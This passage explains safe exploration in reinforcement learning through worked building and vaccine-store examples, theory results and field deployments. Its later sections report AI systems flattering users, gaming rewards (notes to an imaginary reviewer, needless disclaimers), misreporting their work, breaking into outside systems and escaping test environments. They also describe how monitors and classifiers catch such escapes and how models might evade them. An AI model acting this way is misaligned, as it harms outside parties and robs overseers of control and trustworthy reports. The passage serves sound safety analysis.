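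This protects only against errors in the quantities that someone thought to vary. If staff open the windows on hot afternoons but no variant of the simulator has windows that open, all the variants will predict the same wrong temperature. Because the predictions match, they are treated as certain, and the policy isn't penalized for relying on them. SOOPER's later trials can correct the model, but the fallback has to be safe from the first day.

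### What past data can supply

Data logged from the real system are free of the simulator's errors. Wendl and colleagues repeated their car experiment with a starting policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps (roughly ten minutes of driving) and again reported no violations. SBSRL also started from 25,000 recorded steps on the car.

On the car, a safe but mediocre policy collected the data. In SBSRL's simulated tests, the policy that produced the logs could be unsafe, as ActSafe's was during its 200,000 free steps. If only an unsafe policy can produce informative logs, the harm happens during data collection, and the count of violations omits it.

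The operator can also use logs without a model, by reweighting old trials as high-confidence policy improvement does. The estimated average score of a new policy is

(1/N) Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the score of logged trial i, and its weight wᵢ is the probability of that trial's actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. For a trial with many decisions, the weight is the product of one such ratio per decision.

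Suppose the old controller opened a vent with a probability of 50% at each decision and the new policy would open it with a probability of 90%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.8 for a decision to open the vent and 0.2 for a decision not to. A trial's weight is the product of these ratios over its decisions. A common rule divides the number of logged trials by the average squared weight to find how many trials of the new policy the logs are equivalent to. That average is 1.64 for one decision and 1.64ᴴ for H decisions.

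| Decisions per day | 1,000 logged days are worth, if the new probability is 90% | Same, if it is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 days | 990 days |
| 10 | 7 days | 905 days |
| 96 | less than one day | 385 days |

With 96 decisions a day, reweighting can be used to evaluate the small change but not the large one. A model of the dynamics doesn't require multiplying ratios in this way, so it can be used with the same logs to evaluate a very different policy. But its predictions are then about situations that rarely appear in the logs, and the operator again depends on the model's uncertainty estimates being accurate.

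Reweighting also requires that the old controller sometimes did what the new policy would do. The installer's settings always start the chillers at the same time of day, so even years of those logs contain no data on a later start.

A gap like this can make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose the old controller of the vaccine store never switched the cooling off, and a new policy would do so on one day in ten. The logs contain no such day, so the estimate includes none of the resulting spoilage. The operator can detect this by checking the weights, which should average about 1. Here they average about 0.9, because a tenth of the new policy's behaviour is missing from the logs. But if the new policy switched the cooling off on only one day in a thousand, the average would be about 0.999. Any other differences between the two policies make the weights vary, which would easily hide such a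 small difference from 1.

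## How many extra trials does safety cost, and when is safe learning impossible?

Logs and simulators can replace some risky trials, but the controller must run the rest on the real system, where a safety limit restricts which policies it may run. Two papers give very different estimates of how many trials this restriction adds. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, find almost none. Usmanova and colleagues estimate that their log-barrier method, LB-SGD, needs about 1/ε³ times as many trials because it doesn't know the constraints in advance. At ε = 0.1, that is about 1,000 times as many.

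### Why the two estimates differ

SWEET, a method from Huang and colleagues, explores without any reward. It must learn enough about the system to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward specified later. Like ActSafe in its first phase, it builds a model from its trials and runs the policy whose predicted outcome is most uncertain, choosing only from policies that would stay within the limit even in the worst plausible case.

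SWEET starts with more information than LB-SGD. It is given how much every action in every situation counts against the safety limit, so in the building it would be told that 27 °C is a degree too warm and would only have to learn which actions lead to that temperature. LB-SGD gets only a noisy measurement of each policy's overall margin. SWEET's main version also assumes a finite list of situations and actions, so one day's data improve its predictions for every policy that passes through the same situations. SWEET can also compute its final policy from its learned model, while LB-SGD has to approach the limit in real trials and measure a margin that has shrunk to about ε.

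The two papers also use different baselines. Learning enough for every possible reward takes on the order of HS²A/ε² trials even with no safety limit, where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of decisions per trial. A safety limit adds little to this number, which is already far too large. For a building with 50 situations, 3 actions and 96 decisions a day, it is 72 million days at ε = 0.1, leaving out constants.

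The factor of 1,000 compares the guarantees of two particular methods on convex problems. Usmanova and colleagues know of no lower bound for unknown constraints, so a better method might need fewer trials. On non-convex problems they give the factor as d/ε³, or 10,000 for ten settings, but part of that comes from having new noise in every trial.

### What "nearly no" leaves out

The bound for SWEET depends on the safety margin. Let κ be the margin of the known safe policy and Δ the largest margin that any policy has, both as shares of the largest possible cost of a trial. If only the exploration has to be safe, SWEET needs on the order of

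(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

trials. If the final policy must also respect a limit, which may differ from the one during exploration, the term 1/ε² grows to 1/(ε²Δ_min²), where Δ_min is the smallest value Δ can take for any such limit. The table divides these numbers by the number for learning with no limit, at ε = 0.1 and with all the margins equal.

| Margin | Extra factor if only exploration must be safe | Extra factor if the final policy has a limit too |
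|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 631 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 10,100 |

It is therefore fair to say that safety requires "nearly no" extra trials when the margin is wide, but the factor can exceed LB-SGD's 1,000 when the margin is narrow.

To see why the margin matters so much, suppose the controller can learn about a late chiller start only from a policy that breaks the limit. It can still use that policy on one day in ten if the installer's settings on the other nine days keep the average within the limit. The model's uncertainty about this mixture is at least a tenth of its uncertainty about the late start. To predict the late start to within ε, the controller must therefore predict the mixture to within ε/10, which takes 100 times as many trials.

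Such a mixture counts as safe because the limit applies to averages, so the guarantee would not protect the vaccine store.

Huang and colleagues also have a version for problems with too many situations to list, which learns a compact description of the situations. It has to take some actions at random, and a narrow margin limits how often it can. The extra factor in the number of trials grows with the fourth power of the inverse margin, so a margin of 0.1 multiplies the trials by at least 10,000.

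### Allowing small violations, or none

When the reward is known from the start, the same pattern appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. If the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the paper's method needs on the order of SAH³/ε² trials. That matches the lower bound for learning with no constraint at all. If the final policy may not exceed the limit, the number rises to

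SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the largest margin that any policy has. Each decision can now earn or cost up to 1 point, so ζ can be as large as H.

The stricter requirement multiplies the number of trials needed by (H/ζ)², whatever the value of ε. Suppose each quarter of an hour above 26 °C adds 1 penalty point, so H = 96 for a full day. If the most careful policy stays 9.6 points below the permitted daily average, then ζ = 9.6 and the factor is 100. The factor rises to 400 for a margin of 4.8 points and to 10,000 for a margin of 0.96.

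A short calculation gives the same factor. To be sure of staying within the limit, the learner has to aim below it by a margin x at least as large as its measurement error. It can do this by using the most careful policy for a share x/ζ of the time, which lowers its reward by at most Hx/ζ. To lose no more than ε, it needs x to be at most εζ/H, and measuring to that precision takes on the order of (H/ζ)²/ε² trials. A lower bound of the same form holds in a related setting where the learner can test any action in any situation at any time, so a better algorithm probably can't remove the dependence on ζ.

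Neither bound guarantees safety during learning. The promise of no violations covers only the policy that the method returns at the end. During training, the method assumes that unfamiliar actions count less toward the limit than its data suggest, to encourage itself to try them. When the paper totals the violations during training, days below the limit offset days above it.

### Spending only what has been earned

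Some operators can accept short-term losses as long as the total reward stays high enough. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to test new versions of its website without its total earnings ever falling more than 10% below what the old version would have earned. In general, the learner's total expected reward must at all times be at least 1 − α times what a default option would have earned.

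The budget is the total number of points earned above the operator's minimum. In the building, the installer's settings average 70 points a day. With α = 10%, the operator needs 63, so each day on those settings adds 7 points to the budget. A day on the poor policy, which averages 22, uses up 41 points, about as many as six days on the installer's settings add. A day on the policy that averages 72 adds 9 points.

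The operator doesn't know these averages in advance, so the method, Conservative UCB, uses the lowest plausible value of each. It counts a new policy as scoring zero until trials show otherwise, so the first trial of any new policy must wait until nine days on the installer's settings have saved 63 points. After that, it runs the option standard UCB would choose if the budget would stay positive in the worst plausible case, and otherwise runs the default. As trials of a good policy accumulate, its lowest plausible average rises, and the method adds the difference to the budget for past days too.

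With K alternatives and n rounds, ordinary UCB has a regret of order √(nKL), where L grows only logarithmically. The constraint adds a term of order

KL/(αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the default's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, K = 4, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. Leaving out L and constants, the ordinary regret is 200 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after a million, while the added term is 80 in both cases. On a long run the constraint therefore costs relatively little. A simpler method, which saves up enough at the start to cover all later losses, has a guarantee that is worse by a factor of 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in this example.

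On the hardest problems, every method must lose about this much extra reward. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound that also grows with K/(αμ₀), although its constant is only about 1/51. The bound holds even if the total has to meet the safety requirement only at the end. The loss can be much smaller on easier problems, especially if the default is already close to the best option and the alternatives are clearly worse.

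Wu's limit concerns expected rewards, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies it to the rewards the learner actually receives. The idea is harder to use when actions have lasting effects. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), no learner can guarantee that it will always earn at least as much as the baseline, and returning to the baseline may not refill the budget immediately. For example, if an experiment leaves the building overheated, the installer's settings may still score badly the next morning.

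A budget would not protect the vaccine store either, since the controller could save for weeks and then spend everything on one terrible day.

### When the necessary data are unsafe

A safety limit sometimes restricts the most useful trials. In *SaVeR*, Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024) study how to estimate a given policy's average reward as accurately as possible while keeping data collection nearly as safe as a default policy. They construct a problem with three actions whose safety scores (higher is better) are 0.5 for the default, 0.5 + α for the second action and 0 for the third. The third action's reward is also the noisiest, with a variance of 0.25 compared with 0.001 for the other two. An accurate estimate therefore needs many trials of the third action, but the safety limit restricts them because each one scores 0.5 below the default.

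They prove that on this problem, no safe method's excess error over an ideal, unconstrained method can shrink in proportion to 1/n^1.5, where n is the number of trials. Adaptive methods can achieve this rate without the safety constraint.

Despite this result, a safe method can keep learning. Suppose the policy under evaluation uses all three actions equally often, and α is 10%. The ideal method would use 89% of its trials on the third action. A safe one can give that action at most 25%, because the average safety score must stay at or above 0.45. The safe method never catches up with the ideal one. Even when it divides its trials as well as the limit allows, it needs about 3.3 times as many for the same accuracy.

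The proof depends on the third action being very unsafe and on the other two giving no information about it. Mukherjee and colleagues exclude such cases with a "tractability condition", and their method reaches the fast rate when the condition holds. They write that the condition requires more trials as α gets smaller, but their printed formula requires fewer, so the formula is not a reliable guide to which problems are tractable.

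### Why an agent that tries everything may destroy itself

When a single mistake is permanent, no learner can guarantee safety without some knowledge from outside the trials. Liaw and Plaut describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untested actions, one of which brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. The learner can't tell them apart without trying one, so no method can do better than guessing.

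*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents required to find the best behaviour without such knowledge. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it then is. This is a modest standard, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it as long as no action would help. Even so, the paper proves that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer reach its own destruction.

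Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions a hundred times and then never again. One possible environment behaves like the real one for those hundred tries but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st. The agent's evidence can't rule this environment out, and stopping at a hundred would not be optimal in it. The same is true of any other number of tries, so an agent that must be optimal in every possible environment has to keep trying every sequence, including the dangerous ones. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

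The theorem has three main premises, and dropping any of them offers a way out:

- **The agent must allow for every computable environment.** A designer who can assume that similar actions have similar results, for example, can exclude a sudden paradise on the 101st try.
- **The real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever.** An agent that had found such a way could stop exploring, although the existing asymptotically optimal agents would explore anyway.
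- **Destruction stays within reach.** The agent must keep meeting recognizable situations in which some fixed sequence of actions has at least a minimum chance of causing it. A separate thermostat that the controller can't override could remove this chance in the vaccine store, with little loss of useful freedom.

The theorem also doesn't establish how long destruction takes, so it doesn't imply that a particular system will fail within its working life. It is still a reason to avoid one kind of guarantee.

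An agent can also give up the guarantee and explore only when the expected benefit justifies it. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give 1. Trying it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 is only about 1%, and further tries are not worthwhile. An agent that stops trying may miss a large reward.

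### Declining to act

If the system can safely do nothing, it needs no help from a person. In Liaw and Plaut's model, a learner sees each new situation and either runs an existing policy or abstains, which always scores 0. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes by at most a known amount as situations become less familiar.

For the building, abstaining could mean keeping the installer's settings. Suppose a new policy gains 5 points on a familiar 25 °C day, and this gain changes by at most 1 point per degree of outdoor temperature. At 28 °C the policy still gains at least 2 points, but at 35 °C it could lose 5. The learner runs the new policy within a trusted range around 25 °C, except where its data already show that the policy does harm. This range is wider for longer runs, which can absorb larger losses.

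The method makes no queries, and its average regret per round falls towards zero if the situations keep coming from the same distribution. But it learns nothing while it abstains. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is so unfamiliar that one mistake could lose as much as the whole run could gain, no method can make the average regret fall towards zero. Their regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation, so it is useful only when there are few measurements. Some systems, such as a car in the middle of a motorway, have no safe way to abstain.

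### Asking a person

A person could instead check each action before the system takes it and block the dangerous ones, as Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2017. Unless something eventually takes over from the overseer, that person has to judge every action. At ten seconds per judgement, checking the 90,000 answers in the smallest TinyLoRA run would take 250 hours, and checking the 12 million in the Sudoku experiment would take about 17 years of full-time work.

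A learning system can manage with far fewer safety judgements if it requests them only where safety is still uncertain. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2023) presents SABRE, a method that seeks out situations where it is not yet clear whether an action is safe and has an expert label the action safe or unsafe. Under the paper's assumptions, SABRE takes no unsafe actions during training and very probably ends with a nearly optimal safe policy.

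SABRE controls the number of questions, but that number depends on the problem. In the simplest case, the operator has 1,000 possible start times for the chillers and knows that every start before some unknown time is safe and every later one is unsafe. She can then find the boundary in 10 questions by halving the range with each one. If safe and unsafe times were mixed with no pattern, she would need to ask about all 1,000.

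All this assumes that the expert recognizes danger when asked. Cohen and colleagues doubt this for complicated plans, because a person might not see what is wrong with a disastrous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out. Their agent, Mentee, therefore explores by letting a trusted mentor choose the action and learning from the result, rather than by asking whether its own ideas are safe. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it hands over control falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues give no fixed total for these steps, and the agent is an idealization that reasons over all computable environments. It is also not guaranteed to behave as well as possible, since it may never learn about things that the mentor never tries.

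### Practising somewhere safer

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) introduces a method called ASE with the example of a tightrope walker, who can practise on a rope close to the ground before crossing between two towers. The designer gives ASE an initial set of safe actions and a measure of how much the effects of any two actions can differ. When the most promising plan includes an action that might be dangerous, ASE tests similar actions already known to be safe until it can approve or reject the plan.

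ASE uses no human input during learning. It does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps, and that limit grows polynomially with the number of situations and actions, the required accuracy and the time needed to travel between safe situations. With high probability, it never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. A guarantee of 99.9% safety at each step would be much weaker, since it would allow a 63% chance of at least one dangerous action in 1,000 steps.

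This guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the immediately dangerous actions are known and that every situation ASE enters has a safe way back. ASE's bound also depends on the smallest nonzero probability of any outcome. Suppose the operator practises in an empty room with the same cooling unit as the vaccine store. If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 5%, then 59 tries without overheating are enough to rule out overheating with 95% confidence. If overheating could have a probability as low as 0.1%, she would again need about 3,000 tries. The two rooms would also have to behave almost identically for the result to apply to the store.

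## What happens when systems learn on real machines, users and networks?

In 2018, engineers at Google reported that a learning system could safely run the cooling of a server floor after a few hours of live exploration. After the same few hours, the operator in the examples would still be on her first one-day trial. Google's system learned faster because it modelled the floor's dynamics, so it could learn from every set of sensor readings.

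### Cooling a data centre and two buildings

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) fitted a linear model to those readings. The controller uses the model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, reads the sensors and plans again. A linear model has few parameters, so it needs little data, and frequent replanning keeps its errors from building up. They report that the system was more efficient than the existing controllers. One of the paper's reviewers wrote that existing controllers of this kind tend to be simple, conservative and tuned by hand.

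Commercial buildings are harder to control because cooling demand changes with the number of people inside and many chillers must work together. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes live tests that DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems, ran at two sites. Each action set twelve target values and determined whether some equipment was on or off, so the problem was only slightly larger than the ten-setting example.

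According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the team trained the controller on past data because exploring in a live building is expensive and unsafe. In use, the controller rules out actions that might break a limit and picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. It occasionally explores, guided by how uncertain its predictions are. ActSafe and SOOPER also use a model's uncertainty this way, but they come with proofs.

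The team compared the new controller with the existing one by running both in live A/B tests. The new one used about 9% less energy at a university's chiller plant and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

Savings this large don't take long to confirm. Suppose a building's daily energy use varies by 10% for reasons unrelated to the controller. At the usual significance and power, engineers would need to run each controller for about 20 days to confirm a 9% saving, about 10 days to confirm a 13% saving, and more than four years to confirm a further improvement of 1%. They can confirm the first large gain with live tests, but they need a model or a simulator to find the small ones that follow.

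All these figures come from the companies that built the systems. The 2026 survey treats the two buildings as field experiments, not as evidence of lasting, widespread use. It also doesn't count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller is more than predictive control, though Lazic and colleagues call their work reinforcement learning. Either way, the system explored on a working server floor, where a mistake could have overheated the machines.

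### Robots that learn from their own attempts

In a 2025 paper, Jianlan Luo and colleagues used a method called HIL-SERL to train robot arms on precise tasks such as inserting computer parts. The robot learned from demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections by a person who took over when an attempt was going wrong. The team reported near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. The corrections teach and protect the robot, but someone has to watch it closely.

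In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without human corrections in the later part of training. They work at Tsinghua University and two companies, the robot maker AgiBot and Infinigence AI. In their largest experiment, 96 two-armed robots practised packing a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box. The robots started with a policy already trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the table and watched for danger.

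The fleet made 9,834 attempts in one working day, or 660 robot-hours. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 attempts on two robots not used in training. The 95% confidence intervals are about 71% to 86% before training and 94% to 99.5% after, so the improvement is clear. The final failure rate is less certain and could be from 0.5% to 6%.

The method trains the policy to imitate the actions in successful attempts. After a failure, it takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the attempt ended and searches the successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains on those moments more often. For example, if a robot drops the charger, the policy trains more on moments from successful attempts when another robot held the charger in a similar position.

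This looks unlike a policy gradient but is closely related to one. Let J be the probability of success and T the number of action steps in an attempt. When a success scores 1 and a failure 0, only successes contribute to the REINFORCE formula without a baseline. Yu and colleagues show that imitating randomly chosen steps from successful attempts moves the parameters, on average, in the direction

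∇J / (T × J),

which is the direction of the policy gradient. They also analyse a simplified task made up of separate stages, where φ is the chance of failing at a given stage. The benefit of imitating a success at that stage is proportional to φ². If the robot fails 20% of the time when closing the box and 2% of the time when placing the manual, a successful example of closing the box is worth 100 times as much.

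Their theorem covers a single small update and assumes that the successes come from the current policy. Real training takes many updates and also uses attempts by older policies, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a whole run will improve the policy. In a test with 16 robots, training on successes without the search for similar moments gave a success rate of 64.2%, below the starting policy's 79.2%. The full method reached 86.7% with 16 robots, but with only eight it also ended below its starting point. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures.

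The team also compared its method with reinforcement learning on a single robot. On a phone-charging task, the single robot reached 75.8% and the fleet reached 97.5%. But the fleet had 16 robots, so part of its advantage may have come from more data.

Experiments in two related papers were also short. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained one shared policy with ten robots for three hours per experiment. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 robots for four hours, which gave about 60 hours of data on eight tasks. Its system sent a new policy to the robots every 50 training steps. Frequent updates let the whole fleet benefit quickly from what one robot learned, but a bad update also reaches every robot quickly.

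Keeping many machines running is also a problem. In the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet about every 22 minutes, but faults took up only 1.3% of robot time because the other robots kept working. Yu and colleagues calculate that if every update had waited for an attempt from each robot, the fleet would have made a third as many attempts.

These experiments measured whether the robots finished their tasks. They did not show that every policy kept damage below a set limit. Operators stood by, and a failed attempt usually left an object out of place for someone to put back. The same training would need stronger protection if the robots worked around patients or children.

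### A code editor that learns from its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on live users. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept or ignore. According to the company's own figures in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), a newly trained version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

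If both percentages refer to the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Programmers benefited by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want. For example, if they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and ignore 54 instead of 75.

ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, a secondhand summary, explains that Cursor uses a policy gradient to teach the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above a threshold c. One reward that does this gives 1 − c for an accepted suggestion, −c for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

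p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c,

which is positive only when p is greater than c. The model can raise its reward both by making better suggestions and by staying quiet when it is unsure.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor sends new versions to users throughout the day. According to ZenML, one cycle of collecting data and updating the model takes 1.5 to 2 hours. With so much traffic, noise matters much less than it does in a building. Confirming a difference between acceptance rates of 25% and 25.1% takes about 3 million suggestions from each version. Cursor would have enough data after about 20 minutes if every request led to a suggestion, or about three and a half hours if only one in ten did.

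The same traffic exposes many people to a bad update. In two hours, Tab handles about 33 million requests. If an update caused serious harm once in 100,000 requests, it would do so about 330 times before the next version replaced it. If the company first gave the update to only 1% of its users, the update would cause about three cases of harm in those two hours, with a 96% chance of at least one. The smaller test would therefore usually be large enough to reveal the problem, and it would prevent 99% of the harm.

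This works only if someone notices the harm. A programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw and discover the flaw months later, or never. The training program records the suggestion as a success, and every later update based on that record includes the same error.

In March 2026, Cursor extended live training to Composer, another of its models. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, a secondhand news report, describes a cycle of about five hours in which each new version must pass quality checks, including the company's own benchmark, before release. This resembles testing a policy before adopting it, but the checks must be very reliable when they are run so often. If one in ten of the nearly five versions a day were worse than the version in use, and the checks missed 5% of those, users would get about nine worse versions a year.

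### When user ratings get too much weight

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote the following month that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a small trial with users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

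A small change in the weight of a reward can reverse what training favours. Suppose flattery raises an answer's user rating by 2 points and lowers its score on the original reward by 1. If the ratings have weight w and the original reward has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the total by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

Flattery lowers the total by 0.1 points at a weight of 30%, so training discourages it. Raising the weight to 40% makes flattery add 0.2 points to the total, so training encourages it. This is a bias, so more ratings would not have corrected it.

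*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) takes its feedback from users' replies. A reply such as "that's the wrong file" contains more information than a thumbs-down because it identifies the mistake. But a person or another model has to turn the reply into a training signal. If users respond more warmly to an assistant that flatters them, replies will be biased toward flattery, just as ratings are.

### Harm during evaluation

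The most serious known harm from AI agents in 2026 occurred while developers were testing them. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. A model does not learn during an evaluation, because the developer measures what it can do without changing its parameters, but its earlier training still shapes how it acts.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It also mentions an incident in which another of its models took unauthorized actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. In all the Anthropic cases, the evaluators had switched off the usual safeguards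 against cyberattacks to see what the models could do.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that, by the company's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

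Anthropic suspects that flaws in training contributed. Developers train agents on thousands of artificial tasks that are scored automatically, and in some of them an agent can get a high score by cheating. To test the effect of this, the company trained a model on 80 such tasks. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less.

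The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. It doesn't prove that this caused the real incidents, because ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed environments. Anthropic also points out that the models were told in the evaluations that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

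### Problems and pauses during training

Anthropic had found problems during training before any of these incidents came to light. In February 2026, it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier copy. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and scores that an agent could raise by cheating, and put them back only after repairing them.

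After the evaluation incidents, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It built a classifier that watches for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Anthropic had to change the classifier for use in training so that the model would not learn to evade it. If a block lowers the reward, a policy gradient makes blocked actions less likely, but it also favours undetected ways of doing the same thing.

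OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also isolated training more strictly from the internet and extended automatic monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

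OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff must then stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour, which allows 720 actions at a rate of one every five seconds. Anthropic's classifier is much faster, but it can stop only what it detects.

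In another incident, on September 20, an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission during training and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1. During the pause, the company had teams of its own agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, which OpenAI closed.

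The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents since July. That total doesn't separate training from evaluation or other use, so it doesn't measure how much harm training itself has done. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

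Two other delays had different causes. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was sometimes dishonest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents.

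### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On September 29, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, summarizes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning.

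Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating and penalize models that exploit their test environments. The program that scores an answer should not have access to the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans. Developers should also repeatedly test whether their systems are isolated and keep records that agents can't alter. Monitors should automatically pause a run when they detect a dangerous action, before it does harm.

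OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", acknowledging that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's own employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave in the research stage, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring there. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

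### Why practice relies on isolation and rollback

The table lists the cases with reported results. All the figures come from the developers, and none of them gives a rate of harm.

| System | Live trials | Feedback | Main restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google server floor | a few hours of exploration | sensor readings | planning with a learned model | more efficient than existing controllers |
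| Two commercial buildings | live A/B tests after training on past data | energy use and plant readings | actions that might break a limit ruled out | 9% and 13% less energy |
| HIL-SERL robot arms | 1 to 2.5 hours per task | success or failure | a person takes over | near-perfect success |
| 96 AgiBot robots | 9,834 attempts in one day | success or failure | operators on site | success up from 79.2% to 98.3% |
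| Cursor Tab | over 400 million requests a day | accepted or rejected | a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |

None of the published accounts describes a guarantee that covers every policy the system ran. Methods with such guarantees have run on real machines, including SafeOpt on a flying robot, but mostly in small research tests. The cooling controllers come closest to the theory, because they use predictions to avoid unsafe actions. Cursor uses a policy gradient, which the theory covers, but its published descriptions mention no safety constraint backed by a proof.

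The log-barrier methods would be difficult to apply to the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic train, because the methods need a measurable safety margin. A developer can measure how often an agent breaks into another company's systems only by giving it the chance to do so.

Isolation instead allows unsafe policies to run but tries to prevent them from damaging anything important. The strict definition of safe exploration applies to every policy, including those run inside a sealed test environment, so a developer who relies on isolation must define the safety limit in terms of harm to the outside world. This is reasonable if the isolation holds, and it lets a model learn from mistakes that would be unacceptable elsewhere.

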